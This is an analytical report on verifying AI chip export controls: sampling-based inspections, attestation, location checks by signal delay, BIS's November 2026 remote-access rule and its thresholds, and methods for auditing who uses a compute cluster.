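An authority can also do a desk check on electricity by estimating, before a shipment leaves, how much power the servers and their cooling will need. For OBON's purchases, the number of servers has to be estimated from the price. The 27 servers in the Lui case contained H100 chips and cost $282,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion buys about 8,900 servers. If each contains eight chips and draws 10 kilowatts at full load, the servers need about 89 megawatts. With another 30% for cooling and other losses, the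 total is about 115 megawatts.

The price, the 10 kilowatts and the 30% are assumptions. The indictment also mentions the newer B200 chip, and servers with newer chips tend to cost more and draw more power. These two increases partly offset each other, because the total depends on what the buyer pays per kilowatt. If each server costs 50% more and draws 40% more power, the money buys about 5,900 servers and the total falls only to 108 megawatts.

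US officials seem to have reasoned the same way. Engadget reports that they thought OBON lacked the physical capacity for its servers, and gives a figure of 100 megawatts of data-centre space. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a new site of that size would have been reported in the news. On the same assumptions, the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks would have needed about 24 megawatts.

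A shortage of power does not prove diversion, because companies order servers before their buildings are ready. Nvidia told the officials that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity rather than a red flag. But early ordering becomes a weaker explanation as time passes, because AI chips lose value as better ones appear and few companies can afford to leave billions of dollars' worth in boxes for a year.

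An authority that finds a gap can ask the buyer where and when it will switch the servers on. Because the buyer's evidence may be false, the authority should also ask the electricity company, which has its own record of the connection it built and the power it sold. Super Micro's staff apparently wanted evidence of the buyer's capacity, and prosecutors allege that the defendants gave them false leases. However, a meter doesn't identify the machines using the power, so an operator could show the expected consumption by running older servers while the certified ones were elsewhere.

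### On-site inspection

The "high" rating for on-site inspection is defensible if the inspectors do considerably more than count boxes and read labels, though the Super Micro case may make it look odd.

In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the company first sends in the licence, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. On arrival, the inspectors check those people's credentials, which should catch an impostor from a law firm. They then compare a random sample of chips with the list and check the labels for tampering. They also confirm that the equipment works, because a working server is much harder to imitate than a metal case with a sticker.

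Inspectors also need a reliable list of chips to check a site against. BIS has export records, but these show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today. Its ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although operators in the Data Center Validated End User programme must keep them. Without a list, an inspector can still notice that a building is far too small for the chips it is supposed to hold.

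Inspectors do not have time to examine every chip in a large cluster, so they check a sample. Suppose 5% of the certified chips are missing and an inspector picks serial numbers at random. Each chip picked has a 95% chance of being present, so the chance that all 59 chips in a sample are present is 0.95⁵⁹, or a little under 5%. An inspector who checks 59 chips therefore has a little over a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

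The number of checks needed hardly changes with the size of the cluster, provided the cluster is much larger than the sample. But in a cluster of 100,000 chips, 5% is 5,000 chips, enough to matter a great deal to whoever gets them. To have the same chance of noticing 500 missing chips, or 0.5%, an authority needs about 598 checks. The operator must have no say in which chips the inspector picks. If someone has removed whole servers, checking eight chips in one server gives roughly as much information as checking one.

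Replicas make sampling much harder. Suppose the operator has replaced the missing 5% of chips with replicas and an inspector recognises a replica only 30% of the time. Each check then has a 1.5% chance (0.05 × 0.30) of exposing a replica. The inspector needs about 199 checks for a 95% chance of exposing at least one, since 0.985¹⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

The calculation assumes that the inspector has an independent 30% chance of recognising each replica, which is optimistic. Replicas from the same workshop probably share the same faults, so an inspector who can't tell the first from a real server may not recognise the hundredth either. If the 30% is instead the chance that a given inspector knows what to look for, then no sample, however large, will raise the probability of detection above 30%. Training the inspector or testing the machines in another way would be better than checking more of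 them.

The August 2025 audit illustrates this. If all 2,107 servers were replicas, as prosecutors allege, an inspector with an independent 30% chance of recognising each one would have needed only nine checks for a 96% chance of finding a replica. The auditors counted more than two thousand servers. In the Taiwanese case, where 57% of the servers allegedly disappeared, four random checks would probably have been enough if nobody had put replicas in their place. Small samples would therefore be enough to detect diversion on this scale, provided each check has a real chance of exposing a missing or replica server.

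Staff and travel make on-site visits expensive, and BIS has few people relative to the number of chips abroad. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore reserve these visits for high-risk exports and for cases where a cheaper check has found something unusual.

### Video inspections and random returns

An auditor could inspect the chips by video instead of travelling to the site. In one version, the operator installs fixed cameras and the auditor watches over an encrypted connection that the auditor controls. The auditor verifies each camera's identity using a cryptographic certificate stored in its hardware. Each camera is also in view of another, which would record anyone tampering with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers for a similar purpose.

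In the other version, an employee carries a camera through the building as the auditor directs. The auditor may ask to see a particular rack, have a server opened or have the employee hold up a code chosen a moment before. These requests make it harder to substitute a recording or a video that AI generated in advance. Avellar and Grunewald still regard video that AI generates live as a serious threat to remote inspection, which is partly why they rate both versions "medium".

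A video can be proven live and still show fake chips. A camera in the Bangkok warehouse could have sent live pictures of replicas with correct serial numbers on their stickers. The auditor would have learned less than a visitor, who can touch the machines. Video works best where inspectors have already examined the servers and mainly want to know whether anyone has moved them since.

The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and they failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Cameras in a certified data centre have a similar limit. They can show that chips have left but not where they went, and they cannot show anything about a building that nobody has declared.

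To make random return requests, BIS would keep a central register of chip serial numbers and owners, draw numbers at random and ask each owner to send in the chip. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it by an established carrier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would examine it and send it back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

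The short deadline makes it difficult to fetch a chip from far away, but less so from a neighbouring country. A returned chip is also easier to examine properly than one deep in a rack. Embassy staff would still need training and equipment, because an owner could send a replica or a different chip relabelled with the requested serial number. They would also need secure storage for the expensive hardware. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

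They argue that returns would add little to a data centre's work, since technicians replace faulty chips anyway. In the study of 1,056 chips that they cite, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. The added burden depends on how BIS draws the sample. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 45 ordinary replacements a year, so 59 requests to that one site would more than double the replacement work. If the 59 requests were spread across all the chips in a country, operators would hardly notice them, but the sample would then test the country's chips as a whole, and a single operator that had lost 5% of its stock could easily escape detection.

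### Attestation

An inspector who relies on stickers, cameras and paperwork still can't be sure that the chip in the rack is the certified one. Attestation addresses this directly. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key in the chip's hardware. A verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signature that only its key could have produced. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The number is new each time, so replaying an earlier answer doesn't work.

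A non-working replica cannot produce a signature. If the auditors in August 2025 had been able to switch on a handful of randomly chosen servers and request signatures, any replica among them would have failed, even with convincing labels. This would have taken longer than reading labels, and the warehouse would have needed enough power to run a server. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest screening by serial number first, then confirming by attestation of a powered-on chip.

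An attestation shows that a genuine chip replied, but not where the chip was. The reply travels over a network, so the chip could be in another country. Even an inspector standing beside a server has to control its connection to be sure that the reply comes from that machine. Attestation also relies on the key staying inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could produce valid replies without the chip.

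### Location by signal delay

Attestation can provide evidence of a chip's location if the chip's reply is timed. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 800 kilometres, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the landmark.

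The 400 kilometres is an upper limit. Cables rarely run straight, and routers and the chip itself add delay, so the real distance is usually much shorter. Delay can therefore show that a chip is near, but not that it is far away. A chip that answers after 20 milliseconds might be 2,000 kilometres away, or it might be nearby on a slow connection.

The usefulness of the limit depends on how far the landmark is from the border. China's border is about 800 kilometres from Bangkok, so a reply within 4 milliseconds to a landmark there would comfortably rule out China. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, which leaves little room for ordinary network delays. Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within the limit of each one. For this reason, Avellar and Grunewald recommend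 dense networks of landmarks near countries where the risk of diversion is high.

An owner can easily hide a chip's location by delaying its answers. A rule must therefore treat a slow answer as a failure to prove the location and require another check. Making a distant chip look close is harder. A fast private line can mislead a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, but it can't carry a signal faster than light. Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum, so a cautious verifier who doesn't know what kind of link the chip uses should take a round trip of 4 milliseconds to mean that the chip could be up to 600 kilometres away. The landmarks also need protection, because someone who controls one can falsify its measurements.

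Chips cannot respond while they are in boxes, so the method does not work during shipping and storage, when much of the alleged diversion in these cases took place. Requiring the owner to bring each chip online within, say, three months of delivery would reduce the problem. If thousands of servers still had not responded by then, that would itself be a reason to inspect. A buyer whose building was not ready would have to ask for an extension and explain the delay.

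Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the method has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips, but they give no figures for its accuracy. They cite estimates of less than $1 million for developing the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. These costs are small compared with the value of the shipments in the court cases. The "high" rating is based on a prototype and on reasoning about physics, because no authority yet uses the method to enforce export controls.

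Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location software that measures communication delays between its chips and Nvidia's servers. The software will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Nvidia has presented it as an optional tool for managing chips in data centres. An operator might switch it on to support its certificate, but one that has misstated where its chips are can leave it off unless a licence or contract requires it.

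The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would oblige the Secretary of Commerce to require location-verification mechanisms for advanced AI chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, the last step that Avellar and Grunewald record. The bill calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. It does not prescribe signal delay, but signal delay would qualify if it works well enough by then.

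Chips already abroad would be harder to cover. Manufacturers could offer a firmware update for some of them, which a lawful owner might install, but someone holding smuggled chips has no reason to install it. Engadget reports that operators in western China were building data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, and that US officials believe at least that many had already reached the country illegally.

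## Computing capacity shared by remote access

A chip can pass every location check and still run an excluded party's programs. In the example of developers A and B, the serial numbers match the list, each chip signs its challenge with the right key, and the replies arrive within a few milliseconds, even though B uses the chips to train its models 30% of the time. A's certificate would be true if A had certified only possession.

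Customs officers can do little to stop remote use of chips, because the program, data and trained model all travel over a network. The customer opens an account, uploads a program and data, and requests a number of chips. Software called a scheduler finds free chips and starts the job. When training ends, the customer downloads the model weights. A model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit in about 27 minutes.

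The United States briefly had a control on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. BIS never enforced the rule and rescinded it, including the control on weights, in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An authority that wants to keep a company from obtaining a model trained on advanced chips therefore has to act before or during training.

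### Rentals before November 2026

Press reports in late 2025 described two Chinese companies using chips abroad that they could not have imported. Tencent, the internet company, had reportedly contracted with Datasection, a Japanese data-centre operator, to use about 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for more than $1.2 billion. INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, reportedly used Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

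Each B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 15,000 of them have a combined TPP of about 540 million. Each chip is well above the limit for BIS's milder review of January 2026. Tencent could therefore rent chips in Japan that exporters still have almost no chance of getting a licence to send to China.

When the companies made these deals, most lawyers would have called them legal. The controls that took effect in November 2023 required a licence to send advanced chips to a long list of countries. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) reproduces the list, which includes neither Japan nor Indonesia. A separate rule required a licence worldwide for chips "to or for" any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Mondaq, this rule was meant to stop such companies from getting chips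 through their foreign subsidiaries and branches. An independent Japanese operator that buys chips for its own building is not a subsidiary or branch of such a company. Once it had the chips, BIS's 2009 advice appeared to let it rent them to anyone not otherwise barred.

That freedom had a limit. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to a foreign data centre could require a licence if the centre used them to train models for companies headquartered in China. *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (Mondaq, 2025) explains that the warning rested on older rules against helping military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Those rules applied only if the supplier knew of such an end use or of a high probability of one. BIS added that it might put a foreign company that trained models for such purposes on the Entity List, its list of parties to whom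 exports need a licence, even if the company had broken no rule. A data centre with an ordinary commercial customer from China therefore had a reason to ask what the customer was training, but no general duty to refuse its business.

### The threshold of 12 million

The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 added section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, too much computing power to certain companies. The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of all the chips involved. The rule covers access "to or for" companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo ("covered companies"). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*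 (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

The test depends on where a company has its headquarters, regardless of where its staff work. It covers a Shanghai firm's branch in Singapore but not a German carmaker's engineers, even if they log in from Shanghai.

An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832. Dividing 12 million by that number gives 757.96, so 757 chips stay just below the limit and 758 exceed it. National Law Review did the same calculation for other hardware:

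| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units that exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This limit is low by industry standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a supplier send a customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The chips that Tencent reportedly rented total 45 times the new limit, so if both clusters ran equally efficiently, Tencent's could do a year of the work of a cluster at the limit in about eight days.

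TPP is a rate of computing, and none of the law firms' accounts of the threshold mentions a minimum duration. If there is none, the threshold treats short and long rentals alike. A covered company that rents 758 H100s for one day, or 18,192 chip-hours, would exceed the limit, while one that rents 700 for a year, or about 6.1 million chip-hours, would stay below it despite using more than 300 times as many. BIS may have preferred a rate because a supplier can compare it with a planned installation before shipping, whereas total use is known only afterwards.

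It is also unclear whose access a supplier must add together. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same data centre. WilmerHale says the calculation covers the access that companies within the rule's scope receive at the site, which suggests a total of 1,000 chips and a need for a licence. Katten advises operators to track each customer group's computing power against the threshold, which makes more sense if BIS counts the two companies separately. A cautious operator would count them together until BIS clarifies the point.

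The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. Section 744.24 restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip installed in Texas has gone through none of these. National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not cover computing power rented from an American site. Under this rule, a Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 chips in Texas without a licence, while an operator in Norway would need one to offer it 800. One defence of this difference is that US authorities can search a site in Texas and order it to stop, but the difference is hard to reconcile with BIS's stated aim of keeping the computing power itself from these companies.

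### When two sites count as one

An operator with chips at several sites has to count them together if the sites are "linked data centers". Suppose a covered company rents 500 H100s at one site and 500 at another. Each group has a TPP of 7.9 million, well under the limit, but their combined TPP of 15.8 million exceeds it. The supplier therefore needs a licence only if the two sites are linked.

According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the definition, linked data centres are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. Practically every data centre is on the internet, so BIS must mean more than an internet connection. Sites are clearly linked if one scheduler sends the customer's jobs to whichever site has free chips, but probably not if each site has its own accounts, storage and scheduler.

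The summaries differ on arrangements that fall between these. Katten lists the same features as Morrison Foerster but joins them with "or" instead of "and". Two sites that only keep backup copies of each other's data might therefore count as linked under Katten's wording but not under Morrison Foerster's. The customer could also link the sites itself, by renting from two unrelated operators and dividing its work between them with its own software. Neither operator would see the other half of the work, and a supplier that asked both for their customer lists would find 500 chips on each.

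The idea behind the definition is sound for the largest training jobs. Chips that train one model must constantly exchange intermediate results, and they lose time if those results travel between cities. Two separate groups of 500 chips are thus a poor substitute for 1,000 chips in one building. Separation matters much less for other work, such as running many small experiments or answering users' questions with a finished model, which a company can split between unconnected sites.

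Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves covered companies from the rest. An operator may do this in good faith to keep its records clear, or to keep each site under the limit while the customer carries on as before. The network diagram would look the same in both cases, so an auditor would learn more from how the customer's jobs ran across the sites.

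### Customers behind the customer

The January 2026 certificate left open whether a Beijing firm is a "remote end user" if a Singapore company runs jobs on its orders and the Beijing firm never logs in. The November rule deals with this case for data centres abroad. According to its preamble, as Holland & Knight quote it, the word "for" covers access by a customer outside the embargoed countries that trains models for a covered company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. (BIS now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI.)

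The Singapore company's jobs would therefore count as access "for" the Beijing firm. Showing that no covered company has an account is no longer enough for an operator to certify compliance. The operator must also know who its customers work for, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle it to that information.

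The phrase "providing models to" is ambiguous. Suppose a French developer trains a model on 2,000 H100s in Norway and sells it to 300 businesses, one of which is a bank in Shanghai. Read literally, the phrase covers the sale to the bank, which is a covered company. Yet the bank had no influence on the training and would have received the same model had it signed up later. If BIS counts all 2,000 chips as access for the bank, the rule would cover many ordinary software sales. If it counts only the chips that answer the bank's queries, the total may be only a handful, in which case no licence is needed. The narrower reading fits the operative words better, because they concern access to computing power and the bank gets only the use of a finished product.

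The earlier definition of exclusive control suggests a similar line, because the Beijing firm decides which job someone else runs, while the Shanghai bank only buys a finished model. A certificate could use that line even if BIS eventually draws a different one.

### Changes after delivery

Suppose an operator in Norway bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and has rented them to Norwegian companies ever since. In 2027 a Chinese company asks to rent 800. Under the new rule the operator needs a licence, even though no chip moves and nobody exports anything. WilmerHale reports that BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited end use as a "transfer (in-country)", which the EAR govern. The requirement applies to whoever possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, even if that company had no part in the import. Operators headquartered in the United States are not exempt.

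BIS gets around its own 2009 advice by attaching the new rule's licence requirement to the chip instead of the computing service, and by treating a change in the chip's use as a transfer of the chip.

Even a small increase can put a covered tenant over the limit, as when one with 700 H100s asks for another 60. An exporter's certificate that was accurate on delivery may be years old by then, and the exporter won't know about the extra chips unless the operator tells it. Suppliers that ship without a licence after 19 November must warn the recipient that such a change needs BIS's authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The warning doesn't oblige the operator to tell the supplier about the change.

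In the same rule, BIS abolished the Data Center Validated End User programme, whose members had to report on their customers every six months. Many suppliers must instead file a monthly report on shipments to US-headquartered recipients in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to National Law Review, the report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the type, TPP, quantity and date of the goods. The new report is more frequent, but it covers chip sales, so it would not show a tenant who arrives a year later.

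Data centres that already served covered companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. They must hold the licence by that date, so even an operator that applies early depends on how quickly BIS decides. Operators that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", in words quoted by Morrison Foerster.

WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. This is probably because an operator that continues the same service exports nothing and changes no end use, so BIS has no "transfer" to attach the requirement to. BIS can still threaten the operator indirectly, by denying it the next shipment of chips. That threat matters much more to a company that plans to expand than to one whose buildings are full.

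### The exception for recommendation systems

A data centre may exceed the limit without a licence if it provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in a shop or chooses the next video on a social network. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users. Katten adds that the system does not qualify if it generates any text, images, audio, video or software. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power the customer gets and what checks the supplier made.

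A cluster that ranks videos during the day could train a language model on the same chips at night. One such job would end the exception, because the use would no longer be exclusive. The supplier's report therefore has to certify how the cluster is used. This is difficult because the supplier doesn't run the cluster, and the operator may be unable to read the programs that run on it.

The rule is also inconsistent about whether the exception expires. According to Katten, the preamble allows operators serving recommender systems to continue for 90 days but then requires a licence, while the operative text exempts them without a time limit. Operative text normally prevails over a preamble, but Katten advise companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

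### The dispute over earlier deployments

In the rule's most contentious passage, BIS maintains that its 2023 control on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China was never limited to cases where that entity received the chips. On this reading, a supplier also needed a licence if such a company was the real purchaser, directly or through others, or if it was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, with more than 50% of the centre's total computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

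The 50% test and the threshold of 12 million measure different things, and a deployment can fail one and pass the other:

| H100 chips in the data centre | Chips used by a covered company | More than 50% of the site? | More than 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | Yes, 75% | No, 4.7 million |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | No, 10% | Yes, 15.8 million |
| 1,000 | 800 | Yes, 80% | Yes, 12.7 million |

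The small site in the first row needs no licence under the new section but, by BIS's interpretation, would have needed one since 2023. For the rentals to Tencent and INF Tech, the decisive facts would be what share of each data centre the Chinese customer took and what the chip supplier knew when it shipped the chips. The number of chips is not enough to establish either fact.

BIS has a reasonable argument from the wording. The drafters wrote both "to" and "for", so "for" must add something. If a Chinese company picks the chips, pays for them through a long rental contract and uses all of them, the operator can naturally be described as having bought them for that company. The reported sum in the Datasection contracts is about $80,000 a chip, if it covers only those chips. That is more than twice the price per chip of the H100 servers in the Lui case, although the B200 is a more expensive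 chip and the rent also covers power, buildings and staff. A customer that pays this much is in an economic position close to an owner's.

But several of BIS's acts count against the claim that the requirement always existed in this form. The phrase "for an entity" contains no percentage. BIS left in place the advice that computing services fall outside the EAR. In May 2025, when BIS addressed foreign data centres that train models for Chinese companies, it relied on the rules about military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes such training as a red flag for those end uses. If a general licence requirement already covered a data centre's main customer, BIS would probably have mentioned it then.

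BIS published guidance on the 2023 requirement on 31 May 2026. The title of Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) indicates that the guidance confirmed the requirement applies to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. This settles whether the requirement covers a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary that buys chips, but is much less help with an independent Malaysian operator that rents them out.

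BIS's reading is therefore most persuasive where an operator bought the chips specifically for one covered company and the supplier knew it. It is weak where the operator bought chips for the general market and a Chinese customer later took 51%. The National Law Review treats the claim as a retroactive prohibition, which seems fair in the second case but not necessarily in the first.

Operators that want to keep serving such customers after February must apply for a licence, and the application will show how much of the site each customer uses. If a customer uses more than 50%, the operator will have given BIS evidence of what BIS considers a past violation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule does not specify which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. Katten advises speaking to a lawyer before making any disclosure.

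### Renting compared with selling

Before BIS wrote the rule, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had argued that an authority should in some ways prefer rental to sale. A provider can monitor how a customer uses rented chips and can close the account, whereas an exporter cannot control a chip after selling it. On this view, a ban on rental would give up this control and perhaps push customers towards chips that nobody can monitor.

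An operator that rents out a server keeps technical control of it throughout the rental and can stop the customer's programs immediately by closing the account. A server smuggled into China, by contrast, may work for its new owner for years, and the prosecutions over diverted chips show how hard it is even to find out where it went.

Closing a customer's account doesn't recover a model the customer has already downloaded. Suppose a covered company rents 15,000 chips, trains a model in five months and downloads it, and the operator discovers a military connection in the sixth. The operator can stop the company from training another model on its chips, but can't stop it from using the first. Since training takes months and a chip lasts for years, rental limits the damage from a mistaken approval, but only if someone notices the mistake while the job is still running.

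The argument also depends on the operator being willing to check what its customers are doing. An operator whose largest customer pays it hundreds of millions of dollars has a strong financial reason not to ask what a training job is for. If the operator is a foreign company with no business in the United States, American officials have few ways to make it ask. Because the operator controls access, an authority that wants access withdrawn has to get the operator to do it.

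The GovAI argument therefore supports licensed rental under conditions much better than it supports the unregulated rental of 2025. Katten recommend that operators' contracts ban restricted use and resale and give operators the right to audit, suspend and terminate. Such clauses would let an operator do what the argument assumes it can. A licence could require these clauses, as well as periodic reports from the operator on the customer's use.

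BIS's licensing policy is broadly consistent with this. It reviews rentals above the threshold case by case, while a sale of B200 chips to a Chinese company still faces a presumption of denial. A company with no realistic chance of buying the chip may therefore get permission to rent it. For the weaker H200, BIS reviews both sales to China and large rentals abroad case by case. If it lets a company in Shanghai buy 800 of these chips, which it can hardly inspect there, it would struggle to justify refusing the same company the rental of 800 in Norway on grounds of control. Whether the rule makes use of the advantage that GovAI saw in rental will depend largely on how BIS weighs monitoring by the operator, which the accounts of the rule do not describe.

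### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS may not have had the power to write all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it authority over exports, re-exports and transfers, and WilmerHale doubts whether that covers a computing service one foreign company provides to another. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would settle the matter by letting it restrict remote access to controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to a vendor's blog post, Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

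The bill had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November 2026. It lapses if it is not enacted before the Congress that considered it ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. If BIS asks for a new power and then acts without receiving it, opponents can argue that the request conceded that the existing statute is insufficient. BIS can answer that an agency may seek a clearer statute without conceding that.

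The doubt affects some parts of the rule more than others. The requirement for new shipments is fairly secure, because a supplier that ships chips to Norway is exporting them, and BIS has long set conditions on exports according to how the buyer will use the goods. The rule is much less secure for an operator that already has its chips, because BIS has to classify a new rental contract as a transfer, and services that predate the rule do not even involve a change of use. If a court rejected only these parts, an operator could rent its installed chips to a covered company without a licence, but a supplier that knew of the rental would still need a licence to ship the operator more chips.

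## How an auditor can measure who uses a cluster

BIS limits the computing power that certain customers may get, and developer A certifies that no other developer gets any. Checking the limit or the certification requires finding out who used the chips. An auditor would naturally start with the operator's records, because a company that schedules thousands of chips has to keep track of them anyway.

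### Adding up the operator's records

The scheduler's allocation log lists which chips each job received and for how long. Bills show how many chip-hours each customer paid for, and usage data from the servers show how hard the chips worked. Avellar and Grunewald call a check of these records a compute provisioning audit. In their procedure, the cloud provider links every record to a customer, calculates how much computing each job took, and adds up the jobs per customer. It then compares the sum with the chip-hours it billed and reports to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. The calculation uses one formula:

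compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the speed at which chips actually work, as a share of their peak speed. It is well below 100% in training because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. A provider that can't measure utilisation may use a default value or estimate it from the electricity consumed.

Suppose each of A's 10,000 chips can perform 10^15 operations a second and the cluster runs at 40% utilisation for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The total is about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, of which B's 30% is about 3.1 × 10^24 and A's own work about 7.3 × 10^24. If A declares only its own work, the auditor finds 3.1 × 10^24 unexplained operations. As Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities"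 if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At this rate, B would pass that threshold in a little over three months.

The auditor can make the same comparison in chip-hours. The cluster supplies 7.2 million of them in 30 days, and A's own jobs account for 5.04 million. A could say that the chips were idle for the other 2.16 million. It could also claim that its jobs occupied the whole cluster all month but ran inefficiently, since 10,000 chips at 28% utilisation would perform the 7.3 × 10^24 operations that A declared. Or it could record B's jobs as its own, so that all the chip-hours are accounted for.

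An auditor can't refute any of these stories with records that A writes. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the provider collects all the data and does all the calculations itself. This works if the provider is honest and only the customer has something to hide, but not if the provider is concealing the customer. They rate the method's effectiveness as "medium". Ansari considers monitoring through billing records deployable today, because providers already collect the data, but notes that it doesn't cover companies that run their own hardware, as A does. A may also never have billed B.

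Checking the BIS limit of 12 million TPP is easier, because the auditor only needs to know how many chips the customer could use at once, not how heavily the customer used them.

### Evidence from outside the operator's books

Several research groups have looked for evidence other than the operator's own records. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask how rival states could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough if the others failed. The technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the network, and physical sensors such as power meters. The other layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with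 staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until engineers have developed them much further.

An auditor can complement the sensors by re-running part of the declared work. A power meter indicates how much work the chips did, and a re-run tests whether it was the work the operator declared.

| Method | What it measures | What the auditor has to trust | What it could expose | State of development |
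|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's records | Chips, hours and utilisation per customer | The operator | Customers' names, and the size and timing of their jobs | Providers collect the data; regular audits are a proposal |
| Physical sensors | Power, heat or electromagnetic signals | The sensors, and an estimate of what the declared work should consume | Mainly when the cluster is busy | Power meters are common; matching their readings to declared work is an open problem |
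| Network taps | Data moving between machines, or in and out of the cluster | The taps, and guards who ensure that no data bypasses them | Everything, unless the tap releases only fingerprints of the data | Ordinary taps are on sale; a version for AI treaties exists as a design and a simulation |
| Workload attestation | The code, data and model a chip processed | The chip's hardware and system software | Only a test result, if the chip's protections hold | A limited version exists |
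| Re-running a sample | Whether the declared code and data give the declared result | The machines that repeat the work | Model, data and code, unless those machines are sealed off | Researchers have run limited experiments |

### Power and other physical signals

An auditor can use a power meter to disprove a claim that chips were idle. At the earlier estimate of 10 kilowatts for a server with eight chips, A's 10,000 chips draw 12.5 megawatts when busy, not counting cooling. If an idle server draws 3 kilowatts (also an assumption) and the chips were idle 30% of the time, the average would be about 9.9 megawatts. Over the month, the difference would be about 1.9 million kilowatt-hours, which would show on the electricity company's meter.

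The claim that A's jobs ran badly is harder to test. Baker and colleagues list three signs of hidden work: the declared jobs took longer than they should have, the chips used more power than those jobs needed, or the detailed pattern of the signals didn't match those jobs. To use any of these signs, the auditor has to know how fast a competent developer would have run the declared job on that cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

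How small a share of use the auditor can detect depends on the error in the utilisation estimate. Suppose the auditor can establish only that the cluster ran at between 35% and 45% utilisation. The cluster then performed between 9.1 × 10^24 and 11.7 × 10^24 operations, so A's declared work leaves at least 1.8 × 10^24 unexplained. But if B's share had been 5%, A's declared work would have been 9.9 × 10^24, which lies inside the range, and B would go unnoticed. Baker and colleagues concede that sensors outside the chip suit cases where a small undeclared fraction does no great harm. That may be true of an agreement about the largest training runs, but not of a certificate of exclusive control, which rules out even a small share.

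More sensors would reduce the error. A sensor for every chip would require making and installing millions of devices worldwide. One sensor per rack is much cheaper but less precise.

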